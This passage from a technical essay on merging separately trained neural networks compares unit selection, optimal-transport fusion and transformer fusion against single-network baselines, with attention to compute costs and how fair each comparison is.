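$$\sum_j\mathcal L(\theta_j)+\frac k2\sum_j\|\theta_j-\bar\theta\|^2 ,$$

with $k=0.01$ for an initial pull of 1% and an initial learning rate of 0.1. A group of networks can keep both terms low only if there are good solutions close together. In a narrow valley, the small differences that training keeps adding would raise the loss.

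The mathematical case is much narrower than this description suggests. The 2016 analysis covers networks with one or two layers and discrete weights, and its extension to deep networks is a conjecture. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) notes that the standard calculation for the binary perceptron is valid only up to a certain value of $y$. Beyond that value, the predicted number of cluster centres falls below one. Later work also found rare, wide minima in one- and two-layer networks with continuous weights. The evidence for deeper networks comes from experiments, in which wide minima tend to generalise better than narrow ones.

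The theory also counts solutions without modelling how training reaches them. It gives no reason to expect replicas with different initial weights to do better than replicas with the same ones, if both groups have time to spread out and explore. PAPA's results with common and separate starts are consistent with this, but they don't show that wide regions explain PAPA's gains. Much of the improvement could also come from cancelling the noise in each network's last updates.

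## Merging trained networks and training the result

Coupling several networks, or freezing the same weights in all of them, has to begin early in training. Someone who already has two trained networks from separate starts can instead merge them and keep training. The merged network only has to be a good starting point, so it can be useful even if it initially scores far below the original two. But the extra training might have improved one of the originals just as much, so a fair comparison has to include an original network given the same extra training.

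### Choosing units instead of averaging them

Pašen and Boža don't average weights at all. Their method picks the more useful half of the hidden units in two networks:

1. Train two networks, A and B, with the same architecture and different seeds.
2. Join them side by side into one network of double width. Each hidden layer gets the weight matrix
$$\begin{pmatrix}W^A&0\\0&W^B\end{pmatrix},$$
and the output layer averages the two networks' outputs. At this point the joint network is simply an ensemble.
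3. Multiply each hidden unit's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and train the gates and weights together. The zero blocks can now change, so A's units can begin to feed B's.
4. In every layer, keep the more important half of the units and delete the rest.
5. Train the resulting network, which is again the size of A or B.

Gradient descent can't train a gate that is simply open or closed, so the gates are random, with adjustable probabilities of being open. To leave half the units in each layer, Pašen and Boža add a penalty to the loss,

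$$\lambda\left(\frac12-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}P[g_i>0]\right)^2 ,$$

where $k$ is the number of units and $g_i$ is the gate of unit $i$. The penalty is zero when half the gates are always open and the others always closed. Unfortunately, it is also zero when every gate is open half the time, which selects nothing. The strength $\lambda$ therefore starts small, so that the ordinary loss can first separate useful units from useless ones, and grows during training.

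Selecting units from two networks can work where averaging their weights fails. Suppose networks A and B each have two ReLU units and are trained to output $|x|$. Both of A's units have learned $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and both of B's have learned $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so each network is right for only half the inputs. Averaging their weights gives hidden weights of zero however the units are paired, so the averaged network always outputs zero. Keeping one unit from each network provides both halves of $|x|$, and further training only has to adjust the output weights.

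The method therefore tests whether two starts have learned complementary features. Its success says little about whether their weights can be averaged.

### Comparison with one long run

Pašen and Boža used the same total number of epochs for merging as for their best-of-three and long-run baselines. For merging, they used two thirds of the epochs on the two original networks, a sixth on the gates and a sixth on the final training.

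| Task | Merged | Best of three | One long run | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sine wave, squared error | 0.077 | 0.240 | 0.249 | 50 |
| Imagewoof (dog photographs), LeNet | 39.9% | 38.5% | 37.8% | 10 |
| Imagewoof, ResNet-18 | 82.6% | 80.6% | 81.3% | 5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 68.9% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 70.47% | – | 70.28% | none reported |

Best of three is a weak baseline here because each of its networks trained for only a third of the epochs, while the weights kept after merging had trained for two thirds. Choosing among three similar runs can't make up for that difference. The long run is a stronger baseline, but on both ResNet tasks with five repetitions, the worst merged network still beat the best long run.

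Equal epochs didn't mean equal compute, though. Doubling a network's width roughly quadruples its computation, as Pašen and Boža note, so an epoch of gate training costs about as much as four ordinary ones. Merging therefore took about

$$\tfrac23+4\times\tfrac16+\tfrac16=1.5$$

times the compute of the long run. Half as many epochs again probably wouldn't have closed the gap on CIFAR-100 or with ResNet-18 on Imagewoof, since even three times as much training put the long run only 0.5 to 0.7 points above the best short run.

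On ImageNet, an ordinary run given the same compute might have matched the merged network. The two original networks trained for only 20 epochs each, the gates for another 20, and the merged network for a final 90. These 150 epochs used about as much compute as 210 ordinary ones. Extending an ordinary run from 90 to 150 epochs had added half a point, so another 60 could plausibly add the 0.19 points by which merging won. The experiment was not repeated, so that 0.19-point gain could also be random variation between seeds.

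The sine wave task gives the clearest evidence of complementary features. Networks with one hidden layer of 100 units had to learn five full waves from noisy points. Ordinary networks often missed some peaks, while every merged network found them all. The noise alone accounts for an error of about 0.04, so merging removed most of the avoidable error. A single start could also succeed by luck, and the best long run had an error of 0.053, close to the best merged network's 0.049.

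In the version of the paper published in 2024, Pašen and Boža also trained a double-width network on CIFAR-100 and pruned it back to the ordinary size. It scored 68.9%, compared with 69.0% for merging in that version. Pruning needed about twice as much compute, because the network was wide for most of its training, and it couldn't reuse existing trained networks.

But the tie also suggests that separate starts may not be essential. The gain could come from having twice as many units to choose from, wherever they came from. Joining a network to a slightly altered copy of itself would help separate these explanations, but Pašen and Boža didn't run that control.

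### Gains that disappear with further training

A merged network can also outperform its members but still be a poor starting point for further training. In *Linear Weight Interpolation Leads to Transient Performance Gains*, Iyer, Dziugaite and Rolnick (2024) trained copies of one network with different SGD noise (randomness in the order and grouping of examples) and interpolated their weights. Some of the interpolated networks performed significantly better than the copies, but with further training they failed to improve or got worse, which effectively cancelled the gain.

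The quadratic picture suggests one reason. Suppose each copy has settled into jittering around a common minimum, with variance $v$ in some direction. Averaging $N$ copies with independent noise cuts this variance to $v/N$, but resuming training adds new noise. If the learning rate is $\eta$ and the loss has curvature $h$ in that direction, the variance after $t$ more steps is

$$v\left[1-\left(1-\frac1N\right)(1-\eta h)^{2t}\right].$$

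With four copies and $\eta h=0.01$, averaging cuts the variance to 25% of its old level, but continuing the same training brings it back to 90% within 100 steps. Averaging therefore gives training no lasting advantage. The brief jump in accuracy after each PAPA-all average may also come from this temporary drop in noise.

Iyer and colleagues also found that the rise and fall in performance came almost entirely from the harder training examples. That fits the noise explanation, because a little noise in the weights is more likely to change a doubtful answer than a confident one. But they say the interpolated networks end up in unfavourable regions of the loss, which may be a more lasting problem. Continuing training at a much lower learning rate would help tell the two explanations apart, because most of the gain should survive if noise is the cause.

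These results are consistent with the gains from choosing units. The interpolated networks were copies of one network, so they probably had mostly the same features and differed partly in noise. Networks from separate starts can learn different things, and further training can make use of those differences.

### Fine-tuning a matched average

Optimal-transport fusion matches hidden units, usually one to one when the networks have equal width, and then averages the weights. *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport* fine-tuned the resulting averages and, for pairs of networks, also fine-tuned the members with the same range of settings. That makes it possible to separate the effect of merging from the effect of extra training:

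| Networks | Better member | Best fine-tuned member | Matched average | Fine-tuned matched average | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 97.75% | 98.19% | 96.21% | 98.28% | 97.88% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 90.50% | 90.53% | 85.98% | 90.73% | 91.34% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.20% | 93.51% | 77.00% | 93.78% | 93.89% |

For ResNet18, the fine-tuned average beat the better original member by 0.58 points, but fine-tuning a member alone gained 0.31. Merging therefore accounts for at most 0.27 points, or 27 test images. The two CIFAR-10 rows each come from a single pair, and the scores are the highest reached at any checkpoint, so they are only weak evidence that merging helps.

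The gain also depended on the learning rate. In all three tests, the merged start did better than the members at the highest fine-tuning rate and worse at the lowest. This may be because a matched average needs substantial retraining before its blended units become useful, so a short run at a low rate is more effective when it starts from a network that already works.

Even a plain average of two networks can recover. Fine-tuning brought the plain ResNet18 average from 18.49% to 93.49%, almost exactly the score of the best fine-tuned member. But plain averages of larger groups never recovered, so matching matters more there. On CIFAR-100, VGG11 networks gave these results:

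| Members | Best member | Fine-tuned plain average | Fine-tuned matched average | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62.92% | 4.02% | 64.29% | 66.32% |
| 6 | 62.92% | 0.85% | 64.55% | 66.99% |
| 8 | 63.20% | 1.00% | 65.05% | 67.28% |

The matched averages gained 1.4 to 1.9 points over the best member, roughly 40% to 45% of the ensemble's gain. Their standard deviations over five seeds were 0.26 to 0.53 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison didn't include fine-tuned members or a single network trained with the compute of four to eight runs. Averaging eight networks instead of four added less than a point and required four more full training runs.

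Choosing units may work better than averaging matched ones. Pašen and Boža applied their method to the same pair of VGG11 networks as in the CIFAR-10 test and reached 91.13%, compared with 90.73% for the matched average. They used 100 epochs of gate training and 100 of fine-tuning, which took about five times the compute of the matched average's 100 epochs. The extra compute may explain some of the difference.

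### Merged transformers as a starting point

Transformers are harder to match, but fine-tuning can repair a poor match. In *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport* (2023), Imfeld, Graldi and colleagues used *soft* matching, in which one unit can correspond to a blend of several units in the other network. They trained two vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from separate starts, and each reached about 92.3% accuracy. After activation matching, the averaged network reached 24.5% accuracy with one-to-one matching and 60.9% with soft matching.

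After fine-tuning, merged transformers beat their better members:

| Data | Better member, not fine-tuned | Fine-tuned plain average | Fine-tuned soft-matched average | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 64.94% | 64.91% | 65.80% | 68.04% |
| ImageNet | 75.33% | 67.83% | 75.80% | 76.56% |

Imfeld and colleagues trained the member networks until they converged but did not fine-tune them. For the merged CIFAR-100 networks, they tried three learning rates and up to 200 epochs of fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from restarting training at a well-chosen learning rate. The comparison with the plain average is fairer because they also fine-tuned that average, with its own choice of settings. It shows that matching produces a better starting point than plain averaging, particularly on ImageNet, but not that either is better than continuing to train a member.

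Imfeld and colleagues also report that the merged networks reached their best accuracy very quickly, in some cases in a hundredth of the original training steps. Trying a merge therefore takes little extra compute if the networks are already trained. They describe the gain on CIFAR-100 as growing with the number of networks merged, but with activation matching, a merge of six transformers reached 65.25%, slightly less than the 65.35% from a merge of two.

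The merged networks can differ in size. Merging a wider transformer into a narrower one raised the narrow network's CIFAR-100 accuracy from 63.18% to 64.11% after fine-tuning, though the unmerged narrow network had no extra training. *On Cross-Layer Alignment for Model Fusion of Heterogeneous Neural Networks* (2021) merged ResNet34 and ResNet18 networks, which differ in depth. Fine-tuning from the merged network beat fine-tuning from the other initialisations in all five seeds on both datasets. Merging four networks instead of two gave much lower accuracy before fine-tuning, but the merged network was still the best starting point in all five runs.

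*A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) took copies of a pretrained network that were adapted to different tasks, which are easier to merge than networks from separate starts. It merged them in several ways and then trained each result with gradient descent. For a large vision transformer, training from merged weights worked much better than training from the original pretrained weights or random ones, and merges that were more accurate before training also tended to be more accurate afterward.

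This correlation may not extend to separate starts, where a matched ResNet18 average that began at 77% finished above members that had begun at 93%. The baselines are also weaker than they look, because the pretrained weights include none of the fine-tuning that the merged weights already have from every task. The merged start should therefore win unless the final training was long enough to make up the difference.

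### When a merged start is worth its cost

The case for merging is strongest when the networks already exist, the training data are still available and only one network can be deployed. Nearly all the additional compute then goes to fine-tuning, because matching is fast. In *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport*, merging six VGG11 networks took about 15 seconds. A fair comparison gives the best single network the same fine-tuning and the same choice of learning rates. If there is only enough compute for a short run at a low learning rate, the best single network is probably the better starting point.

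Another option is *distillation*, which trains one network to reproduce the outputs of a larger network or an ensemble, and can start from merged weights. On handwritten digits, *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport* distilled a network into one of half its width. Averaged over four seeds, the smaller network reached 98.18% accuracy starting from random weights, 98.22% from its own trained weights and 98.30% from a merge of the two networks. The highest and lowest averages differ by only 12 test images. Distillation needs no matching and can combine networks with different architectures, so it is worth considering alongside merging when there is enough compute for a long final run.

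Training several networks *in order to* merge them is harder to justify, because the same compute could go into one longer run. The best evidence for it comes from choosing units in small image classifiers, where merging did better by more than a point but used about 1.5 times the compute. Merging is most likely to help when longer training has almost stopped helping and separate starts still miss different things, as they did with the peaks of the sine wave. An ensemble is a quick check to run before merging. If it barely beats its members, there is probably little to gain from combining them.
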